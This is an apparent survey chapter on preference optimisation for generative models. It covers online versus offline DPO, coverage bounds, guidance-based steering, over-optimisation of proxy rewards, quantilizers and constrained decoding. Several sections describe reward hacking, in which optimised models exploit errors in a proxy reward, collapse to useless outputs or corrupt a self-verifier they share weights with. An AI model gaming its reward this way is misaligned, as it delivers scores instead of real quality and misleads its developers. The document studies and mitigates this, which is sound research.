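By 2024, several studies had found that iterative versions of DPO, which collect new outputs during training, outperformed the offline version. That year, Tang and colleagues tested possible explanations, including the data, the loss function and model size. Later experiments isolated some of these factors more cleanly.

Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that generates the training answers. They refreshed it after every update in fully online training, while in offline training the starting model generated all the answers. A program scored the mathematics answers by comparing each final answer with the known one. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the chat answers, and each DPO pair for chat consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt.

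In the table, the mathematics columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the chat columns give scores from GPT-4o as a judge.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
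| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO perform similarly, although online DPO learns from pairs of outputs and GRPO from the scores of whole groups. The source of the outputs matters more here than the choice between these two losses. The outputs don't need to be refreshed constantly. In mathematics training, refreshing them every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, although the same interval made chat training unstable. Less frequent refreshing also lets the developer generate all the answers for an interval in parallel.

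All runs within a task used the same source of scores, so a better reward model can't explain online training's lead in this experiment. However, the evidence covers only one starting model, and the chat judges are language models that may share some preferences with the reward model. AlpacaEval corrects for length, which makes it less likely that longer answers alone produced the gains.

Online DPO also largely avoided likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers become less likely, in these runs. Adding a term to protect their likelihood brought no benefit. But the models lost variety. In the mathematics runs with refreshed outputs, the entropy of the next-token distribution fell sharply, and a penalty meant to prevent this was hard to tune.

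### Why fresh outputs can help

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses *coverage* to explain the advantage of online training. The paper describes each output by a list of features and assumes its reward is a weighted sum of them. Comparing outputs reveals a feature's weight only if the outputs differ in that feature. For example, if nearly all the base model's answers are polite, comparing them reveals little about how much politeness affects the reward.

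The coverage number C measures this problem. It is the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, the variance under the target distribution is at most C times the variance under the model that generates the data. C equals 1 when the two distributions match, and a large C means poor coverage. C never exceeds the largest factor by which the target makes any output more likely, which is 5.9 in the four-output example.

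Let ε be the error that the developer will tolerate in the estimated weights. In the worst case, any offline method that uses outputs from the base model needs a number of comparisons proportional to

C/ε².

Online DPO needs a number on the order of the larger of

R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε),

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Here R limits how far the target's weights can be from those of the base model, and C is the worst coverage of any model within distance R of the target. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 1,000,000 for offline training and about 39,000 for online DPO. The omitted constants can be large, so these figures show how the requirements grow, not how many comparisons a real project would need.

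Online training needs fewer comparisons because each batch improves the next. A first batch of roughly C comparisons gives a crude estimate of the weights. The updated model is closer to the target, so its outputs vary more in the features that matter, and the next batch provides more information. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

The first batch still has to contain about C comparisons, so online training cannot easily learn about outputs that the base model almost never produces. Kim and colleagues propose taking half of each batch from a fixed distribution, designed before training to vary every feature. In their theory, two rounds are then enough, and C no longer affects the number of comparisons. Designing this distribution requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt, which would be a serious obstacle for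 language models.

These results assume that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the judgements, that the model can represent the target, and that the labels come from the true reward. If the labels come from a faulty reward, the policy converges on the preferences implied by that reward instead.

Online DPO also needs a reference model from which to measure divergence. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping the base model throughout. If each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, the effects of the reward multiply, and after K perfect rounds the policy is proportional to

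p(x) · exp(K · r(x)/β).

In the four-output example with β = 1, D's share rises from 29% after one round to 65% after two and 98% after five. Adding rounds therefore has the same effect as lowering β, even though the developer never changed β.

In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, however, keeping the reference fixed increased the risk that answers would become very short and less accurate. Updating the reference made training more stable, but it also meant that training no longer aimed for the original tilted distribution. That may be acceptable when a program checks answers against known solutions, because the developer wants as many correct answers as possible. When a reward model overrates outputs like D, updating the reference makes the error worse.

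### When stored outputs work better

A policy's own outputs are not always the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for one or two rounds of DPO. Each round used either stored answers from UltraFeedback or new answers from the model itself. A preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so differences in labelling do not explain the results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

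| First round | Second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored answers | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored answers | Stored answers | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored answers | Own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own answers at every stage and reached 44.5% when trained on them in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from stored answers in the first round, but much more from its own answers after that. Phi-2 got slightly worse after a first round on its own answers, although the differences for that model are small.

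Sun and colleagues divide training into an early stage, when a model needs varied answers, and a later stage, when it needs good ones. They say Llama-3 had reached the later stage before the experiment, and Zephyr reached it after one round of training on stored answers.

Coverage offers a similar explanation. The offline bound of Kim and colleagues depends on the model that generated the data, which need not be the model being trained. Stored answers from other models may cover the target better than a weak model's own answers. Once the weak model improves, its own answers can become more informative. Sun and colleagues did not measure coverage in this way, so the connection is only plausible.

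### How much the reward model contributes

Unlike offline DPO, iterative DPO also often trains an explicit preference model to label the new outputs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ask why this should help when both methods start from the same comparisons. A preference model trained on those comparisons can't add information to them.

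Zhang, Zhou and Cai trained a reward model to stand in for the human judge, so that they knew the true reward. They used it to label a dialogue dataset and to evaluate the results. They then trained an explicit preference model and an implicit one, which is the scoring rule that DPO creates, from the same starting models and comparisons. The explicit model estimated the judge's preferences more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst answers in sets of two to 16 new ones.

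One likely reason is that the implicit model can memorise noise. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the implicit model learned the random labels perfectly, while the explicit model stayed at chance. The explicit model adds only one output to the language model, whereas the implicit reward depends on the probability of every word in the answer.

Zhang and colleagues then developed DP3O, which trains an explicit preference model on the fixed comparisons, without generating new outputs, and uses its probabilities as extra labels for DPO. If the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning, that figure helps set the training target, so training is less likely to widen the gap without limit.

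The table gives the average win rate against two opponents: the starting model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers. For the last two columns, the researchers gave 30% or 45% of the comparisons the wrong label.

| Method | Training time (hours) | No added errors | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
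| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With no added errors, DP3O closes half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The explicit preference model therefore explains a substantial part of iterative DPO's advantage, and generating new outputs probably explains much of the rest. Lanchantin and colleagues similarly found that online runs kept a clear lead when the offline runs had the same source of scores.

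The last column shows that repeated training on a poor reward can make a policy worse. Flipping 45% of the labels leaves them with little information and makes the preference model unreliable. Offline DPO still beat its starting model in 52% of comparisons, but iterative DPO did so in only 17%. Its win rate fell in each round because each round trained the policy on new mistakes by the same preference model.

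### Proteins, DNA and product assortments

Outside language, comparisons between steering and direct policy training mostly use predicted outcomes. In the SDPO experiments described earlier, the DNA and protein figures came from trained predictors, including the figures that showed SDPO ahead of two reinforcement learning methods. Laboratory tests could still produce a different ranking, because a sequence may score well on two predictors only because they share the same errors.

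Simulated customers avoid that problem, since the researcher knows exactly how they behave. *Diffusion-Based Data-Driven Assortment Optimization* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller choosing which products to display. Adding a product can reduce revenue if customers buy it instead of a more profitable one. The seller has only past records of which products were on display to each customer and what that customer chose.

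Their method, D3AO, learns two models from these records. A neural network predicts customers' choices, and known prices turn its predictions into an estimate of revenue. A discrete diffusion model learns which assortments the seller tended to offer. To generate a new assortment, D3AO starts from a random list of products and revises it over 100 denoising steps. At each step, it adds to each product's log-odds of inclusion

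guidance strength × (estimated revenue with the product − estimated revenue without it).

If the diffusion model gives a product a 50% chance and this term equals 2, the chance rises to 88%. Guidance is weak in the early steps, when the list is mostly noise, and strongest at the end.

Liao and colleagues tested D3AO with 20 to 100 products and 10,000 records, and evaluated its assortments by their true expected revenue. Guidance greatly improved on the unguided diffusion model and came close to the best possible revenue in almost all settings with simple customers. Classical methods based on the correct type of customer did about as well. When there was a mixture of customer types, the classical methods were based on the wrong behaviour, and D3AO did much better.

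Generated assortments often earned close to the best revenue without being the best assortment. In one set of tests, 68% were exactly optimal with 20 products, but only 1% with 100. The highest revenue among the 256 assortments in each run is an optimistic figure, because a real seller wouldn't know which assortment earned it. The average is more informative, and it fell noticeably when the records came from randomly chosen assortments instead of ones that tended to earn more. The main comparisons don't include a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they support learning guidance from offline data but don't show that it beats training the policy directly on the reward.

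### Changing the strength after training

Some methods train a model once and leave part of the decision until it generates an output. The simplest adjusts the strength of steering. If p is the base model and p* is a model trained to the tilted distribution, then for any mixing weight w,

p(x)^(1−w) · p*(x)^w ∝ p(x) · exp(w · r(x)/β).

The mixture is also a tilted distribution, with β replaced by β/w. Setting w to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained one. In the four-output example, a model trained with β = 1 produces D 29% of the time. This share falls to 14% at w = 0.5 and rises to 65% at w = 2.

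Liu and colleagues introduced this idea for language models in 2024, and Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *DeRaDiff*, extend it to diffusion models. Mixing the probabilities of finished images directly would require summing over every denoising path, so DeRaDiff mixes the two models at each step. Each model predicts a bell curve for the next state. When the two curves have the same variance, the mixture keeps that variance and its mean is

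(1 − w) · base mean + w · trained mean.

Step-by-step mixing is an approximation. The earlier states A (a reward of 0 or 3) and B (always 2) have h values of 10.5 and 7.4 at β = 1. For w = 0.5, the correct values are 2.74 and 2.72, so the sampler should treat the two states almost equally. Step-by-step mixing instead uses the square roots of the β = 1 values, which are 3.25 and 2.72, and favours A by 19%.

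The approximation worked well in experiments, by the measures used. Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL, an image generator, at six strengths. They used each model to imitate the ones with weaker steering and compared average scores on 500 prompts. On PickScore, a model of human preferences, the average error over the 15 pairs was 0.00036, about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation of 0.0014. Similar average scores don't establish that the images are equally varied. Values of w above 1 eventually degraded the images in ways that resembled reward hacking.

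DeRaDiff runs two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation per image, but it lets a developer try different strengths of the reward's effect without training a new model for each. DeRaDiff can also weaken or remove the effect of a reward that turns out to be faulty, but it can't replace that reward with a different one.

### Changing the reward after training

In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) use a reward that can be changed after training. They trained a small language model to write molecules as text, given any selection from 25 properties such as molecular weight. The model learned which molecules have which properties, but training included no reward. A user supplies the reward later as a formula, for example one that favours a molecular weight near 400 and few hydrogen-bond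 donors.

The sampler draws several property profiles from real molecules and computes the reward of each. For every possible next token, it compares the token's probability given a profile with its probability given no profile. If a profile makes a token more likely, the sampler raises the token's weight when the profile's reward is above average and lowers it when the reward is below average. Suppose two profiles have standardised rewards of 1 and −1. If a token is twice as likely under the first profile as under no profile, and half as likely under the second, its weight rises by a factor of four at the guidance strength used in the experiments.

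This method, called RCFG, is another approximation. It estimates the average final reward after each token rather than the average of exp(r/β), so even a perfect estimate would not give the usual tilted distribution. It also assumes that the profiles reachable from an unfinished molecule resemble those in the whole dataset. With eight profiles, the model has to run nine times per token.

Peysakhovich and Berman compared RCFG with training the policy directly by reinforcement learning on 24 rewards. RCFG achieved much of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, without any training on the new reward and without losing variety. For each reward, they trained the policy with 16 different settings for 1,000 updates each, then ran the best setting for 2,000. Each update used 84 molecules, for a total of about 1.5 million per reward. They computed all the properties with standard chemistry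 software, and nobody made or measured the molecules.

When the user already knows the best property profile, asking the model for that profile works better than RCFG on average. But asking directly failed on four rewards that combined a high value of one property with a low value of another that usually rises with it. Few molecules in the training data had such a profile. Both RCFG and reinforcement learning did better on these four rewards.

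For some rewards with no upper limit, reinforcement learning generated valid molecules that scored higher than the best profile drawn from the training data and were very unlike the molecules in the training set. Peysakhovich and Berman say it is unclear whether this is successful optimisation or reward hacking. RCFG is less likely to find such molecules because it chooses only among tokens to which the base model already gives a reasonably high probability.

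A developer can also use guidance to prepare for direct policy training. Peysakhovich and Berman trained the model for 50 steps to imitate its own guided output, then began reinforcement learning. The model reached high rewards faster than when reinforcement learning started from the base model, but it was again trained for one fixed reward.

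## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Steering with a faulty reward usually helps at first. As the steering gets stronger, more of the gain in score comes from errors in the reward, and true quality often stops rising and then falls. Developers can limit the damage by steering less, but this works much better against some kinds of error than others.

### The winner's curse

Suppose every output is worth exactly 5 points, and the reward model scores it 4, 5 or 6 with equal chance. The errors average zero, yet best-of-4 selects an output scored 6 about 80% of the time, and the average winning score is 5.79. The selected output is still worth only 5, because the scores differ only in their errors and picking the highest favors overestimates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

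When outputs differ in quality, choosing the highest-scoring one favors both high quality and errors that raise the score. Suppose quality and error are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is their sum. On average, half of the winner's score is then error. With N = 16 outputs, the winner's average score is 2.50 and its average quality is 1.25, whereas a perfect reward would give an average quality of 1.77. With N = 1,000, the average score is 4.58 and the average quality is 2.29, compared with 3.24 under a perfect reward.

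Quality still rises with N in this example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that independent noise slows this rise without reversing it if quality follows a bell curve and the noise either does too or stays within a very narrow range. Rare, large errors can reverse it. Suppose the reward is exact, except that one output in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets 100 extra points by mistake. The winner's average quality is 1.5 with N = 10 and 2.3 with N = 100, but only 1.4 with N = 1,000, because 63% of batches that size contain at least one of these outputs.

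Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how many extra samples are needed to offset bell-curve noise in the reward. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, best-of-N achieves ρ times the gain of a perfect reward. With ρ = 0.5, matching a perfect reward's best of four takes about 31 samples. But the rule failed in their own experiments. A scorer of computer programs with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of what a perfect scorer would at N = 4,096, while a language model judging code achieved 74% at N = 32 with a correlation of 0.12. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it selects samples, because selection depends mostly on the highest scores.

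### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem. They used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because measuring the true reward at many levels of optimisation would have required an enormous number of human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning with PPO.

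The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at N = 150, a divergence of about 4, best-of-N would need about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence with much less computation, because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

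Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

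They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, so the curves may not hold for more capable models.

### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can steer with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

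σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and nothing is known about the rest. Once K exceeds that term, further steering cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises the useful divergence by about 2.3, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many samples.

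Aouad and colleagues tested this by training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly with √log M, so extra data brought steadily smaller gains. For the smallest proxy, however, √log M fitted barely better than log M (an R² of 0.992 against 0.990). The experiments did not include human labels or policy training.

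Offline preference optimisation has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and finds that the formula fits well. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

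True reward does not always decline over the range of N that experiments cover. Reddy and Karmakar had scorers choose among short programs, then ran the chosen programs to measure their true quality. When the set of possible programs was small, the quality of a simple scorer's choices peaked near N = 512 and was well below that peak by N = 2,048. When the set was much larger, quality levelled off with a similar scorer and was still improving at N = 4,096 with a stronger one.

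### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues study where steering should stop. They say that reward hacking occurs when, beyond some setting, true reward is lower although proxy reward and divergence continue to rise. The *hacking threshold* is the setting at which true reward peaks. (Their formal definition takes the largest setting with this property, but on a curve that keeps falling there is no largest one. Their formulas use the peak.)

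Only the order of the scores matters to best-of-N, so they replace each proxy score with its rank u, the share of base outputs that score lower. In one of their examples, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises until u = 0.92 and then drops to zero. The results follow from an exact formula:

| N | Average proxy rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
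| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

Their main theorem applies to methods that shift probability steadily towards higher ranks, including best-of-N. With these methods, average true reward changes direction at most once as steering gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 60th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward or in the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then has an average true reward of 0.20 at N = 1, 0.30 at N = 3, 0.005 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 10,000, so the average changes direction twice. The proof relies on a result about a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with N. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank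 increases. Developers usually can't confirm this for the highest ranks, where they have the fewest examples.

Two variants of best-of-N allow finer control over the strength of steering:

- *Soft best-of-N* draws N outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). A large β makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very small β gives ordinary best-of-N.
- *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. If the reward is the proxy rank, the result is very close to the tilted distribution. At the same average reward, its divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 higher.

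Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune finds the best setting for any of the three methods. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, then looks for the setting at which a small increase in steering no longer changes average true reward. For best-of-N, this means solving

∫ r_true(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

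The middle factor is positive for ranks above exp(−1/N) and negative for ranks below it, so raising N slightly makes outputs above that rank more common and outputs below it less common. At the solution, the resulting gain and loss in true reward cancel. In the example above, the solution is N = 12.5. A solution can also be a local minimum, so it helps to check true reward on either side.

In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. A reward model's scores were the true reward, and the proxy used the same scores with the order reversed among the top-scoring summaries. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

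In the second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues treated scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or 25% label noise, then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. Tuned soft best-of-N reached about the same peak true reward as ordinary best-of-N, then stayed nearly level as N grew. In some runs, true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to steer.

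HedgeTune helps a developer stop at the right point, but it doesn't correct the proxy. It needs some true-reward data, which might come from people, tests or a more expensive model. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration, but a new base model, a new proxy or a different mix of prompts could move the turning point and require another.

### More cautious selection

Some methods try to limit the damage without knowing where true reward peaks. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that in the worst case, best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times

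min{ 1, ε√N },

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's outputs. To see how the loss can grow with N, take a bad output that appears once in N draws and that the reward model overrates by ε√N. It adds only ε² to the average squared error, but it turns up in 63% of batches. A reward model can therefore look accurate on average and still pick badly from a large batch.

Pessimistic selection lowers a score when there is reason to doubt it. One common way is to train several reward models and use the lowest score that any of them gives. Suppose three models give output C scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and output D scores of −1, 4 and 6. D has the higher average, 3 against 2, but the method selects C because its lowest score is 1.8 and D's is −1. The method also rejects good outputs that are unusual, since the models' scores are likely to differ on those too. It does not help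 when all the models have the same error, which is likely if they were trained on the same comparisons.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, can be used without identifying which scores are doubtful. It ranks the base model's outputs by reward, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. A developer can approximate this with q = 0.1 by drawing 100 outputs and choosing uniformly at random among the ten with the highest scores. An output with base probability p(x) appears 100 · p(x) times in the batch on average, and each copy has at most a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so the output's final probability is at most 10 · p(x).

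A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model. For any non-negative measure of harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base model's, however wrong the reward is. If 1 in 10,000 of the base model's outputs causes serious harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns such an output at most once in 1,000 runs on average.

Best-of-N has a similar limit, with N in place of 1/q, but a quantilizer gets more reward for the same limit. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's outputs have an average proxy rank of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10. Drawing more candidates doesn't loosen the quantilizer's limit as long as q stays fixed.

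A quantilizer doesn't favor higher-reward outputs within the top fraction, even where the reward is right. It also limits good outputs as strictly as bad ones. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 solves it at most once in 1,000. The guarantee is useful only if the base model is already safe enough, since a harm in 1% of base outputs could occur every time with q = 0.01. In the four-output example, q = 0.2 keeps only C and D, and the unacceptable D makes up 25% of the results, exactly five times its base rate.

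### Fixed rewards and shared weights

So far, the reward has stayed the same while the outputs changed. When one network both generates outputs and scores them, the reward may change too. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, study Scale-RAE, a model that generates images and answers questions about them. They trained it with GRPO, and the reward was how strongly the model itself favoured "Yes" when judging whether an image matched its prompt.

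The frozen version computed the reward from a copy of the original weights, while the shared version used the weights being trained. Both versions trained the same parts of the network, and neither let the training signal pass directly through the reward calculation. The shared reward could therefore change only as a side effect of training the generator.

Both versions failed. In all five runs of each, the model's own reward rose while the average score from three outside reward models fell. Scores on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen reward and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal and varied, but details were wrong, such as a van instead of a white truck.

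Chen and Pan also tested the reward model on a fixed set of good and bad images. The chance that it scored a good image above a bad one stayed at 81% when its weights were frozen but fell to 63% when it shared weights with the generator. Sharing weights damaged the reward model, in addition to letting the generator exploit its existing errors.

Keeping the reward fixed prevents only that extra damage. As the generator changed, the correlation between the frozen reward and the outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The frozen reward still worked just as well on the original images, but the generator was now producing different ones. Updating the reward with its own labels helped only briefly, and each update helped less than the one before. A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem either, because the settings that still allowed the model to learn also let image quality fall.

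Scores from outside the loop worked better. Chen and Pan let the reward change for the first 250 updates, then froze it. With this change alone, the GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9. When the outside models also scored one image in 16 during training, the score rose to 54.4, and a fuller version of the method reached 60.2. These results are for policy training, but guidance and best-of-N leave the base model unchanged, so a fixed reward goes out of date more slowly. Strong selection can still reach outputs that the reward scores inaccurately.

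Reddy and Karmakar found a similar benefit from real measurements. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs, using a simple reward model fitted to 1,600 test results. In two of the runs, they refitted the reward model every 25 steps on 10% of the latest programs, using labels from either real tests or a language model. The last run used the real tests directly as the reward.

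| Reward during training | Final reward-model score | Final result on real tests | Best result during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests | – | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed reward, the model ended up writing useless programs about 17 tokens long. Refitting the reward on test results preserved much more of the model's ability than refitting it on a language model's labels. But even the model trained on real tests finished well below its best result, so reward error can't explain the whole decline in the other runs. Picking the highest of many noisy averages also inflates each best result. Reddy and Karmakar report only one run of each kind, and they were testing their own proposal.

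### Which errors limited steering contains

Limiting steering works best against large reward errors on rare outputs, provided the limit caps how much likelier any output can become. Best-of-N with a small N and quantilizers both do this. A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3 and returns a one-in-a-million output at most once in 100,000 runs. Another distribution with the same divergence can return that output about 20% of the time, and a large enough reward error can push the tilted distribution that far. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that reward hacking can persist under a KL penalty when very large errors are not rare enough.

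Small random errors mostly waste samples, so they need less protection. Errors that favour common outputs are harder to contain. If 30% of base outputs are too long and the reward model prefers long answers, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may return an overlong answer every time without breaking its limit. Weaker steering reduces the effect of such errors but doesn't remove it.

No amount of steering is safe if the reward leaves out something important that conflicts with what it measures. Suppose a reward measures how confident an answer is but not how accurate it is, and the most confident answers are less accurate. Any steering then lowers accuracy, so the best setting is no steering.

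Tuning can't detect an error that the proxy reward shares with the scores used as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that human judges sometimes choose outputs that only appear to meet their aims. If the proxy learns the same mistake, the measured true reward can keep rising while real quality falls, and tuning with HedgeTune would then lead to too much steering.

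## Can a constraint be enforced while the output is being generated?

A generator can always obey a rule if a program can work out, at every step, which choices can still lead to a valid output. This is practical for many text formats. For most other rules, developers have to estimate which choices those are. This makes valid outputs more likely, but some outputs still break the rule.

### Penalties and constraints

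The simplest way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty c from the reward of every output that breaks the rule. A finite penalty makes violations rarer but not impossible. If half of all outputs would otherwise break the rule and β = 1, a penalty of 5 still leaves 0.7% of outputs in violation. The rest of the reward can also cancel the penalty, since an output that breaks the rule but scores 5 points higher elsewhere has the same total reward as one that complies.

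A constraint gives every violation a probability of exactly zero and keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) argue in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* that safety-critical systems need constraints because penalties don't guarantee that outputs are valid. Rejection sampling, which discards invalid outputs and draws again, satisfies a constraint exactly but is slow when valid outputs are rare. Enforcing the constraint during generation avoids finishing outputs that went wrong early.

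### Blocking tokens that break a format

Many text formats can be described by a finite automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a symbol that the text may contain next. The text may end only in certain states, called accepting states. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses an automaton that accepts only "cat" and "cut". The only arrow from the first state is labelled "c". The next state has arrows for "a" and "u", and both lead to states where only "t" can follow.

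To enforce the format, the system tracks the current state of an automaton as the language model writes. Before each token, it sets to zero the probability of every token that would make a valid ending impossible, then rescales the rest to sum to 1. This is called token masking. The model might write "cat" as "c" and "at" or as "ca" and "t", so the automaton needs arrows for every token that spells part of a valid text. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes token masking as now a standard part of the software that runs language models.

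Masking guarantees a valid text only if it reaches an accepting state before the token limit. Kim and colleagues used masking to try to make GPT-2 Large follow 110 patterns, some of which required a particular word at a particular place. Only 20.5% of the outputs matched. When the required word was unlikely, the model often kept adding letters to the previous word, which the automaton allowed, until it ran out of tokens. An automaton that also counted the remaining tokens would prevent this.

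Masking can also distort the distribution. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a model that writes random binary digits under a rule that at least one digit must be 0. With three digits, seven of the eight possible strings are valid, so each should appear 14.3% of the time. Masking has no effect until the text is "11", when it forces a 0, so "110" appears 25% of the time and each of the other six strings 12.5%.

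The distortion is worse when valid endings are rare. Suppose a model starts 90% of its texts with A and 10% with B, and that 1% of its continuations after A are valid and all of those after B are. Only about 8% of the model's valid texts start with A. Masking still starts 90% of texts with A, because a valid ending exists, and then forces the model into continuations it would rarely write. To get the right proportions, the sampler must weight each token by the probability that the model would reach a valid ending after it. That probability is the value function V for a reward of 1 for valid texts and 0 for all others.

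### Checking unfinished texts

An automaton is one example of what Botta and colleagues call a process verifier, a program that decides whether an unfinished text can still become valid. Rejecting a bad token as soon as it appears can take far fewer draws than rejecting whole texts, as in the earlier example of texts without the letter c.

A process verifier can also simplify problems that are hard in general. The knapsack problem is to choose numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target. Checking a finished choice only requires adding the chosen numbers, but finding a valid choice is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every list. With a perfect process verifier, the sampler can go through the list once, making at most two verifier calls per number to check whether the target is still reachable with or without it.

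However, the verifier must now do the hard computation, because answering those questions is itself NP-hard. A process verifier is most useful when its answers are easy to compute, as they are for a small automaton.

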